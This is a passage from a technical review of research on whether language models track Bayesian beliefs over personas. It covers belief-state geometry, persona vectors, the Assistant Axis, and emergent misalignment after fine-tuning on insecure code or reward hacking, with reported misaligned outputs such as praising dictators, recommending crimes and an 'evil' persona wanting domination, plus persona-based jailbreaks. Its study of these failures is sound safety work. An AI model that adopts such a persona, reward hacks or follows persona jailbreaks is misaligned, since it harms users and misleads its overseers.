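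Das then looked for attention heads that keep speakers apart. For each audio model, he took the text-only model it was built from (in one case, a related model), gave it six written passages, and ranked its heads by how far their attention moved to whichever passage the question was about. He then forced the heads in the same positions as the top hundred in the audio model to attend to one speaker's stretch of the recording. The audio models then described that speaker on 81% to 95% of trials, compared with 12.5%, 15% and 45% when he used a random hundred heads from similar layers. Das concludes that audio models keep speakers apart with mechanisms that their text models already had.

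However, each person in the recordings spoke once, in a single block, so a head that tracked the fourth block would pass the test without identifying the speaker. Recordings in which two people alternate would better distinguish tracking a speaker from tracking a position. Das's intervention also directed the heads to the exact location of the chosen speaker's words, and finding those words is the hard part of the task. He notes that his results show what a model can do through these heads, not necessarily what it does without the intervention.

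Telling speakers apart also requires much less than inferring their character. A court stenographer can attribute every sentence to the right witness without judging who is lying. Likewise, a model could attribute every line correctly and still predict the same next statement from an honest witness as from a dishonest one.

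## Whether a posterior can be read from a model's activations

A model's answers can show that it treats honest and dishonest witnesses differently, but not whether it holds a probability for each kind. To find out, researchers have to examine its activations. Three findings together would show that a model holds a posterior and uses it:

1. A fixed readout of the activations matches the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the same text.
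2. The readout changes by the right amount with each new token.
3. Editing the activations to encode a different posterior gives the predictions that follow from the new one.

Whether a posterior can be read from a model's activations depends on how much calculation the readout may do, as in the two-author example. Most researchers allow only a linear map, which multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds up the results.

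### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for posteriors in small transformers trained on hidden Markov processes in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit in a repeating cycle. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the cycle has to work out which of the three comes next.

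| Digits read so far | 0 is next | 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Write η for the reader's three probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ for a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After reading x, the new belief is

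η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

Shai and colleagues call η the belief state. Its three probabilities sum to one, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

Three rows of the table give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digit after that. The chance that this second digit is 0 is 1/2 before the network has read anything, 1/4 after "1, 0" and 1 after "0, 1". A network that stored only its next-token prediction would therefore predict worse one step later.

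In their main experiment, the researchers used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, so a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. They trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences, recorded 64 activations from its last layer at every position of every possible input, and fitted a linear map from these activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

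A flexible enough regression can find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several controls. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design alone.

The Mess3 result could mean only that the network stores its own next-token prediction, because Mess3's beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second process, in which two random bits are followed by a third that depends on both. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs closely (R², the share of variation explained,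 was 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). This result required combining the activations of all layers, because no single layer contained the full pattern.

A readout that is right at every position must also change correctly from one token to the next, so these experiments meet the first two requirements for small processes. Shai and colleagues did not test how the network computes the updates, but *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) identifies an algorithm by which attention can carry out a restricted form of belief updating.

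Later work covers texts with several hidden variables, as a story with an author and characters would have. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that networks trained on several independent hidden factors track each one in its own nearly perpendicular set of directions. This saves a lot of space, since separate posteriors over five factors with three states each have ten free numbers in total, compared with 242 for a joint posterior. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to processes that influence each other, and reports that inserting a false belief about one process steers that belief separately from the others.

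### Pretrained models and more natural text

Those networks had trained only on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead prompted six pretrained open models with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov process. They used 40 processes and designed 30 of them themselves, so the models were unlikely to have seen those 30 before. On the last 5,000 letters, linear maps from the activations recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. For two of the four families of process, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than the correct next-token probabilities did.

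The models' outputs were less accurate. Qwen3.5-9B's were typically about as accurate as the predictions of a reader who remembers only the last three to five letters. The activations apparently contained more information than the model used.

Balcells and colleagues also edited the activations at the last ten positions to match the beliefs from another sequence. The models' predictions then moved towards those the inserted beliefs implied, while inserting random beliefs had no such effect. But every belief determines a next-token prediction, so the edit may have worked only by changing the part of the activations that encodes this prediction. The researchers leave open whether the rest of the inserted belief affects later predictions.

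Inferring which process produced the text is different from inferring that process's current state. By the last 5,000 letters the models' predictions had stopped improving, so the readout mainly concerns the current state. A persona is more like the process than its current state, which is a reason not to treat these results as evidence of a posterior over personas.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary prose for which the posterior could still be calculated. As a teacher model generated the text, a hidden variable with eight values steered its activations in one of eight directions. The variable kept its value for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to a neighbouring value on a ring. Jerpelea trained a new 110-million-parameter model on this text and compared its activations with the exact posterior.

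The best linear readout had an R² of 0.49 and identified the variable's current value 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the teacher's probabilities. On the same documents, the readout from a control model, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other value, had an R² of 0.41 and was right about 52% of the time. Most of the readout's performance therefore came from information about the style of recent tokens, and a smaller part from what the model had learned about how the variable moves.

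The evidence is weaker for text that nobody has manipulated. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, to search Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. It found 13 candidates, but only a few passed a test of whether a point's position predicted more than any single feature did. The paper calls the evidence preliminary and warns that unrelated features can happen to cover a triangular region.

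### From activations to weights on tasks

Yan and colleagues take a different approach, in which the activations themselves supply the corners of the triangle. They trained small transformers on sequences from three hidden tasks, such as three biased dice. For each task they averaged the activations late in many sequences and subtracted the overall average, which gives that task's vector, θ. They then described each activation h as

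h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν

Here μ is the average activation at that position and ν is the contribution of the latest token. The weights β are never negative and sum to one. After subtracting μ and ν, an activation at the centre of the triangle has a weight of 1/3 on each task. An activation halfway from the centre to θ₁ has a weight of 2/3 on the first task, and an activation at θ₁ has a weight of 1 on it.

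This procedure does not force the weights to equal the posterior, so comparing the two is a real test. For sequences in which each token depends on the one before, the weights explained 98% of the variation in the exact posterior, compared with 16% for random vectors of the same length.

Yan and colleagues also replaced the task weights in the activation with random ones, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The KL divergence between the network's output and the mixture given by the new weights fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Steering towards only the most heavily weighted task reduced it to 0.09, which suggests that the network averages over tasks rather than selecting one. When two of the three task vectors were swapped, the divergence was 0.14, so the edit's effect depends on which vector represents which task.

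The method fails when the context has no adequate short summary. In one test, the hidden task was a long string of nested brackets scattered among random digits. At some positions, the task and the last few brackets explained almost none of the variation in the activations. Ordinary prose also has long-range structure, and it is an open question which kinds of text allow a short summary.

### Three personas in two chat models

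In the persona experiment mentioned earlier, Yan and colleagues used prompts that list first-person statements typical of psychopathy, interest in science or agreeableness, and end with "Another statement about myself:". The researchers built each persona's vector from the activations at the end of three prompts of 128 statements, then tracked the weights on new prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the psychopathy prompts gave these results:

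| Statements | Weight on psychopathy | R² of the three-persona description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

These figures come from layer 6, which the researchers selected because it had the largest gap between the weight on the correct persona and the weights on the others. They also report that gap as their result, so random variation between layers could inflate it. They also chose the three most distinct of the five personas they had measured. The choice of layer seems to have made little difference to the final weight, which averaged 0.925 for Llama at layer 12, the layer Bigelow and colleagues had used in their earlier study. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the final weight was 0.955 at the selected layer and 0.88 at layer 12.

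The choice of layer matters more for interpreting the weights. The layer selected for Qwen was layer 1, the output of the network's first processing block. Yan and colleagues point out that a single attention layer can compute a pooled summary of the statements. Such a summary could reflect the statements' vocabulary without any inference about the person who made them.

Both ends of the curve are also largely fixed in advance, so only the path between them could show Bayesian updating. With no statements, all three prompts are identical, so each weight is exactly 1/3. With 128 statements, the prompt resembles the ones that defined the persona's vector, so that persona's weight should be near 1 whether the model assigns the persona a probability of 99% or 60%.

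Prompts with mixed evidence suggest that the weights are not an ordinary posterior over three rival personas. The researchers mixed statements of psychopathy with statements of interest in science in prompts of 32 statements, and the weight on psychopathy rose almost in proportion to its share. A posterior would change this gradually only if each statement were very weak evidence. Even if each one shifted the log odds by only 0.2, a prompt with 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones would put the probability of psychopathy at 0.96. A running average of the statements would produce a proportional response. The two traits are also compatible, since a psychopath can be interested in science, but the weights must sum to one, so more weight on one trait leaves less for the others.

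In a version with yes-or-no questions and five personas, the persona weights correlated with the log odds that the model would answer as the persona would (0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen). But both quantities rise as examples accumulate, so a high correlation is not surprising. Yan and colleagues did not edit the weights, and they say that causal tests in pretrained models have yet to be done.

### Persona vectors

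Other researchers start from a single trait. Chen and others introduced persona vectors in 2025, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes their method.

1. Pairs of system prompts tell the model to show the trait or to avoid it, and the model answers the same questions under both.
2. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't match their instructions.
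3. At each layer, the persona vector is the average activation over answers with the trait minus the average over answers without it.

The traits were evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination. Steering with a trait's vector brings out or suppresses that trait, depending on the sign. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a model with a high activation along the evil vector writes that it wants "domination" and would invite Hitler to dinner. The paper proposes that these vectors are "gateway features", single directions that give access to a wide range of behaviour already stored in the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that developers can use the vectors to monitor a model's character without retraining it.

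A steering vector can do things its name doesn't suggest. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a vector made to control sycophancy with ready-made vectors for various roles. Each role vector is the difference between a model's activations in that role and its activations as the default Assistant. The role vectors rivalled the specialised one at controlling sycophancy. Changing a trait by steering with a vector therefore doesn't show that the model represents the trait along that vector.

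### How to construct the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used 275 roles, including *editor*, *oracle* and *ghost*, to build the direction they used to measure persona drift. Each of the three models they studied answered 240 questions under five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed answers that were out of character, and the researchers then averaged the activations for each role. This direction, the Assistant Axis, is the average for the default Assistant minus the average of the roles the model had fully adopted.

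Another analysis found the direction that best separated the roles from one another, without specifying the Assistant. In all three models this direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as *reviewer* and *consultant*, and the default Assistant lay close to the reviewer and consultant end. At the middle layer, the direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 (a value of 1 would mean the same direction).

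Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to take on other identities. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally identified itself as a language model, but when steered away it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Extreme steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering toward the Assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around a model's safeguards. Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, which raises the activation along the axis only when it falls below a set minimum. In two models, this cut the rate of harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests.

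Two results suggest that much of the axis exists before post-training. When the researchers ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on answers written by its post-trained version, the main directions separating the roles were nearly identical to those in the post-trained version. They also used the axis from post-trained models to steer base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose.

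In the first test, the base model read text that the post-trained model had written in character, so some of the similarity may come from the text. The second test is stronger because the base models wrote their own completions. It shows that the direction was already associated with helpful people in these models, but not that they already had an Assistant.

### Why a trait direction is not yet a probability

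The position of an activation along a trait direction has no natural scale. A value of 6 may indicate more sycophancy than a value of 3, but the way the direction is constructed doesn't determine what probability either value corresponds to. Bigelow and colleagues, who treat steering as a change of prior, had to use the model's behaviour to fit the conversion to probabilities.

Even a well-calibrated scale might not separate the strength of a trait from the probability of a persona. Suppose one reader is certain that a writer's statements are true 67.5% of the time. Another thinks the writer is equally likely to be author A, whose statements are true 95% of the time, or author B, whose statements are true 40% of the time. Both expect the next statement to be true with probability 0.675, so a direction that tracked expected truthfulness would have the same value for both. But their posteriors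 differ, so after one false statement the first reader still predicts 0.675, while the second predicts 0.44.

Different personas can also be at similar distances from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found this for *angel* and *demon*, although the demon gave more harmful answers. A developer therefore can't tell from distance to the Assistant which other character has become more likely.

A model may also represent its posterior along a curve rather than a straight direction. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a pretrained model's posteriors over numerical distributions lie on curved surfaces in its activations, and concluded that effective edits have to follow the curve. If posteriors over personas also lie on curved surfaces, moving in a straight line could produce activations that don't match any posterior the model would normally have.

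### Which requirements researchers have met

Researchers have met all three requirements for toy processes. In the small transformers of Yan and colleagues, the weights match the exact posterior, follow it as evidence accumulates, and change the predictions as intended when edited. Balcells and colleagues studied pretrained models reading artificial letter sequences and met the first two requirements for the processes they selected. They met the third only partly, since their edits may have worked through the next-token prediction alone.

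For personas, none of the three conditions has been fully met. No one has calculated the correct posterior for a chat model reading a person's statements, so there is nothing to compare a readout with. The persona weights rise with evidence, as a posterior would, but no one knows whether they rise by the right amount. Steering changes character, often dramatically, but no one has set a persona's probability to a chosen value, say 0.7, and shown that the model then behaves as a reader with that belief would.

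## Whether fine-tuning acts as evidence about the Assistant

A prompt affects a model only within one conversation. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, changes the weights and so affects every later conversation. In the persona selection model, both are evidence about the Assistant, so training on an answer y to a prompt x raises the weight of the characters who would give it. For any two characters φ and ψ, Bayes' rule gives

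log odds of φ against ψ after training = log odds before + log [p(y | x, φ) / p(y | x, ψ)]

Training on an answer doesn't change the relative odds of two characters who would give it equally often. A harmless-looking answer can therefore shift the odds a great deal toward bad characters if they are mainly the ones who would give it, while a harmful answer may not shift the odds if a good character would give it too.

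Fine-tuning programs use gradient descent, not this equation, so whether the result amounts to a Bayesian update over characters is a separate question.

### How close gradient descent comes to Bayes' rule

Imagine a network in which training can change only one number, the log odds L of a malicious persona against the ordinary Assistant. One step of gradient descent on log loss then changes L by

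ΔL = η × (posterior − prior)

Here η is the learning rate, the prior is the persona's probability before the example, and the posterior is the probability Bayes' rule would give after it. The change is always in the right direction, but its size is usually wrong. Suppose an answer is 25 times as likely from the malicious persona, and η is 1.

| Probability before | Bayesian probability after | Bayesian change in log odds | Change from one gradient step |
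|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 3.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.9996 | 3.22 | 0.01 |

Because the step depends on the current belief, the order of the examples matters. Suppose the network starts with a probability of 0.5 on malice and is trained on two answers, one that favours malice by 25 to 1 and one that favours the ordinary Assistant by the same ratio. A Bayesian ends at 0.5 in either order. With a learning rate of 4, gradient descent ends at 0.31 if the malicious answer comes first and at 0.69 if it comes last. New training can therefore partly erase old training, even when both deserve equal weight. A second pass over the same examples also moves L, although a Bayesian would learn nothing from the repeats.

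More generally, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that gradient descent on random samples of the data, with a constant learning rate, eventually settles into a stable distribution over the network's weights. With suitable settings, this distribution approximates a posterior, but over weights, not personas. Fine-tuning also commonly departs from the conditions for this result, because developers lower the learning rate during training and stop after a short run.

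The closest match is in reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀. The training then maximises

average of r(x) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x) is the reward for output x and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this is equivalent to approximating a posterior, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the formula:

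π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), which is highest when π equals π*. A strong penalty keeps the update small, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out.

This theorem concerns a posterior over texts, which changes how each author writes as well as how much weight each author gets. Suppose a model starts as the mixture of careful author A and careless author B from the earlier example, and receives a reward of 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one. With β at 1, A's weight rises only from 0.90 to 0.93, while B's rate of true statements rises from 0.40 to 0.64. Reweighting the two authors alone would raise the overall chance of a true statement from 0.895 to 0.913, but the optimum is 0.959. Most of the improvement comes from changing how the authors write, which the equation for persona weights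 leaves out.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that training works like inference about a character comes from Betley and others (2025). They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that their model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The broad effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

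To derive the effect from Bayes' rule, suppose that 1% of authors are malicious and that they are 25 times as likely as other authors to write such code. One example raises the odds that the author is malicious from 1/99 to 25/99, a probability of 20%. A second example from the same author raises the probability to 86%, and a third to 99%. Someone willing to sabotage code is also more likely to praise a dictator, so a higher probability of a malicious author also changes the model's answers on other subjects.

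The number of examples is a problem for the Bayesian account. If a single Assistant wrote all 6,000, even a likelihood ratio of 1.01 per example would add about 60 to the log odds, making a Bayesian almost certain that the Assistant is malicious. The observed rates of 6% and 20% would then have to be how often a malicious character acts maliciously. That is possible, since such characters often behave well, but nobody specified the rate in advance. Alternatively, gradient descent may have moved the model's belief much less than Bayes' rule would.

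Marks and colleagues report that the model that learned archaic bird names later stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Suppose that one author in 10,000 lived in the 19th century, and that such an author is 500 times as likely as others to use an archaic name. One example then raises the probability that the author lived in the 19th century to 5%, and two raise it to 96%.

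The rival hypothesis is that the author is a living enthusiast who likes old names. If the enthusiast and the 19th-century author would both use old names every time, the likelihood ratio between them is one, and their relative probability depends only on the prior, however many examples there are. The answer about the 38 states suggests that the model gave real weight to the 19th-century author, but not that the weight matched how common such authors are.

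The bird names also count against one rival explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on insecure code leads to broad misbehaviour by eroding the model's earlier safety training. That could explain why a model becomes less safe, but not why it would answer as if this were the 19th century.

### When the prompt asks for the bad behaviour

If a likelihood ratio causes the broad effect, changing the ratio should remove it. Suppose an honest Assistant adds a security hole unasked in 0.1% of cases and a malicious Assistant does so in 2.5%, which gives the ratio of 25. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson, and both supply it 90% of the time, the ratio is one and the log odds should not move. Marks and colleagues give this explanation for inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the bad answers in the training data but add an instruction to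 produce them, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried the method on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model picked up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals.

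The next experiments used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that cheat on a task's scoring, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The same instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misalignment in all three. The models still showed the narrow behaviour without the instruction. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt describing the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. The instruction therefore has to describe the behaviour, as the likelihood account requires.

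Training on the dataset of tastes made the model misaligned, even though the answers in it are harmless, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still "perceives" malign intent, which the instruction explains away. For this to be Bayesian inference, the odd tastes would have to be more common among malicious characters, or among trolls and other provocateurs. That is plausible, but it is an assumption made after the result was known.

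Tan and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not involve character. An instruction that makes the bad answer less surprising lowers the loss, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. In the idealised network, a malicious answer changes the log odds of the malicious persona by 0.19 if the persona's probability starts at 0.01, but by only 0.01 if the instruction has already raised it to 0.99. Bayes' rule would add 3.22 in both cases. Inoculation may therefore work partly because gradient descent is not exactly Bayesian.

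The most useful experiments change the likelihoods. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob answers in Spanish and one called Alice answers in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" suppressed the general habit of answering in Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" was less effective at suppressing capitals, so learned associations help, but not reliably.

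A similar result concerns reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and others found that learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment. They eliminated the misalignment by first training the model on documents that broke the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. In Bayesian terms, the documents brought the likelihood ratio of a hack close to one. The persona theory predicts this result, while an account based only on the content of the bad answers has trouble explaining it.

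Inoculation doesn't remove all misalignment, however. Tan and colleagues could still bring it out in inoculated models with a short system prompt about the code the models write. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and others in which inoculation hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the training context. If the training examples had carried no evidence of malice, there should have been no misalignment left to hide. The models may instead have learned that the Assistant is malicious in certain settings.

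### The toxic persona feature

Wang and others looked for the change of character inside the network, using a sparse autoencoder to study versions of GPT-4o that fine-tuning had made misaligned. Marks and colleagues report that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. Steering with this feature amplified or suppressed the bad behaviour, depending on the direction. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents, so the fine-tuning had strengthened a feature that the network already used for such characters.

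The persona vectors of Chen and others support the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues report that system prompts, examples in the context and training data all move a model along the same vectors. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, how far fine-tuning shifted a model along a vector correlated strongly with how much of the corresponding trait it then showed. Marks and colleagues conclude that training can be regarded as conditioning, because prompts and training use the same representations. This is reasonable as a claim about the mechanism, but shared representations don't show that either prompts or training shift the model by the amount Bayes' rule would require.

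Several 2026 studies extend the finding to open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning four models on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those for the Assistant's identity. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of unrelated prompts, respectively. Nadaf compared three such models and found that training had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, as we would expect if they shared one persona.

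Nadaf also tested whether that direction existed before the harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. He then used the differences in its activations to find a small set of persona directions. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

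The removal also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it may have taken away the model's ability to play any reckless speaker rather than a separate link between narrow and broad misconduct. Nadaf acknowledges this. All his measurements also come from one model.

### The base-rate objection

A critic of the persona selection model can argue that it would have explained the absence of emergent misalignment equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless or poorly trained programmers, very few of whom wish anyone harm. If language models trained on insecure code had stayed as friendly as before, a defender could have said that they had correctly inferred a careless author. On this view, explaining emergent misalignment afterwards provides little support for the theory, and only surprising predictions made in advance would provide much.

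A defender can reply that the theory requires only that malice become more probable than it was before fine-tuning, even if it remains improbable. The code also doesn't look like ordinary sloppiness, because the user asks for something simple and the code has a glaring vulnerability for no reason. It is harder to argue that the bird names support the opposite conclusion, since it would be odd to claim that old names are evidence of a modern writer.

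Comparing models before and after training accounts for the rarity of malice, but not for careless authors. Suppose 1% of authors are malicious and write such code with probability 0.25, 19% are careless and write it with probability 0.5, and 80% are competent and honest and write it with probability 0.01. Malicious authors write it less often than careless ones because they prefer holes that nobody will notice.

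| Examples by the same author | Malicious | Careless | Competent and honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 19% | 80% |
| one | 2.4% | 90% | 7.6% |
| two | 1.3% | 98.5% | 0.2% |
| three | 0.7% | 99.3% | below 0.1% |

The first example raises the probability of malice, because it makes a competent author unlikely. Further examples lower it, and by the third it is below its starting value. If a malicious author were more likely than a beginner to write such code, the probability would instead rise towards one. So the theory makes a definite prediction once someone has measured how probable the training answers are under each character. A researcher could measure this by prompting the original model to write as a saboteur, a beginner and an expert, and recording the probability of each training answer in each role.

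The calculation also assumes that the examples share an author. If 6,000 different people wrote one example each, every one of those people would have a 20% chance of being malicious under the earlier figures, but the next author would still have only a 1% chance. Fine-tuning could then teach the model about insecure code without changing the Assistant.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under one of 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default position. The further a prompt moved them, the more closely the behaviour stayed tied to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. One would expect this if answers given in another role are weaker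 evidence about the usual Assistant.

They also moved a prompt asking for a playful style closer to the default by training the model to respond to both in the same way. Behaviours the model later learned under the playful prompt then spread more widely. For flattery, the gap between the rate under the training prompt and the average rate under other prompts fell from 26 percentage points to 6. Earlier training could have the same effect on a Bayesian reasoner, by giving it evidence that the playful speaker and the Assistant are the same person.

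Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same content did. This is a problem for a theory in which any bad author in the training text counts as evidence about the Assistant, but less of a problem if only the Assistant's own turns and statements about it count. Marks and colleagues cite a model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German without having seen an example.

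### Tests of how far a lesson spreads

If training is evidence about character, bad answers on several subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same number on one subject. Suppose a generally reckless adviser has a prior of 0.001, and recklessness confined to any one subject has a prior of 0.01. After bad medical advice alone, the narrow explanation is 10 times as likely as the general one. To explain bad advice on four subjects without general recklessness would take four separate faults, with a joint prior of 0.00000001 if they are independent, so the general explanation is then 100,000 times as likely.

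Nadaf tested this by fine-tuning on a fixed amount of bad data spread over four subjects. The log probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose by 128 units, compared with 115 for a harmless mixture of the same size and variety. The rise was also about 13 units larger than when he trained on each subject separately and added the four weight changes. But when he subtracted the change in the log probability of good answers, the bad mixture had a smaller rise than the added weight changes. The bad mixture produced misaligned answers 27% of the time, compared with an average of 15% for single subjects, but the difference was not statistically significant. The harmless mixture produced them only 1% of the time, so general degradation from fine-tuning does not explain the misalignment.

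He also looked for the effect of intent at the start of training. The first gradient step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on identical code presented as educational. The difference was about 7% of the effect common to both, and a step on ordinary friendly chat favoured misaligned answers more than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The difference between the first steps fits the persona account, but the later behaviour does not, and the contrast that Betley and others had found did not appear in this small model.

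Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely bad behaviour on one subject tracks bad behaviour on another. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter, varying the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. They converted each rate of bad behaviour to its position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of training subject and new subject, the converted rates fell close to a straight line, which was mostly the same for all five models. A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth well for flattery (median share of variation explained 0.94) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67).

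Regular lines like these suggest that one underlying quantity drives both rates, as a shared persona would. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along a line, as seeing more or less of the same evidence would move a Bayesian. But the slope of the line for unsafe advice depended on which layers the researchers trained. The slope relating unsafe home-repair advice to unsafe medical advice was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If both lines start at 5% unsafe repair advice when half the medical advice is unsafe, then when 84% of the medical advice is unsafe, the repair figure would be about 16% on the steeper line and 10% on the other. Bayes' rule doesn't explain this difference, because the training answers, and therefore their likelihood ratios, are the same in both cases.

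Mukherjee and colleagues saw no such difference for flattery, which spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers they trained. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for explaining this kind of spread by how similar the training data look in the network's representations, without appealing to human-like characters. Similarity could explain why some behaviours spread further than others, and why layers matter. It would need more assumptions to explain why an instruction asking for the bad answer, or documents that excuse it, stop the spread.

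The persona account also leaves open what kind of character fine-tuning produces. As *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out, the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether it explains all of the model's behaviour. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that training a model to play a character can produce fluent imitation with little change in what the model internally treats as true, whereas emergent misalignment changed this representation broadly, well outside the subject of the training data. A formula with one weight per character would describe both cases as an increase in a new persona's weight, even though the model seems to be acting a part in the first case and what it treats as true has changed in the second.
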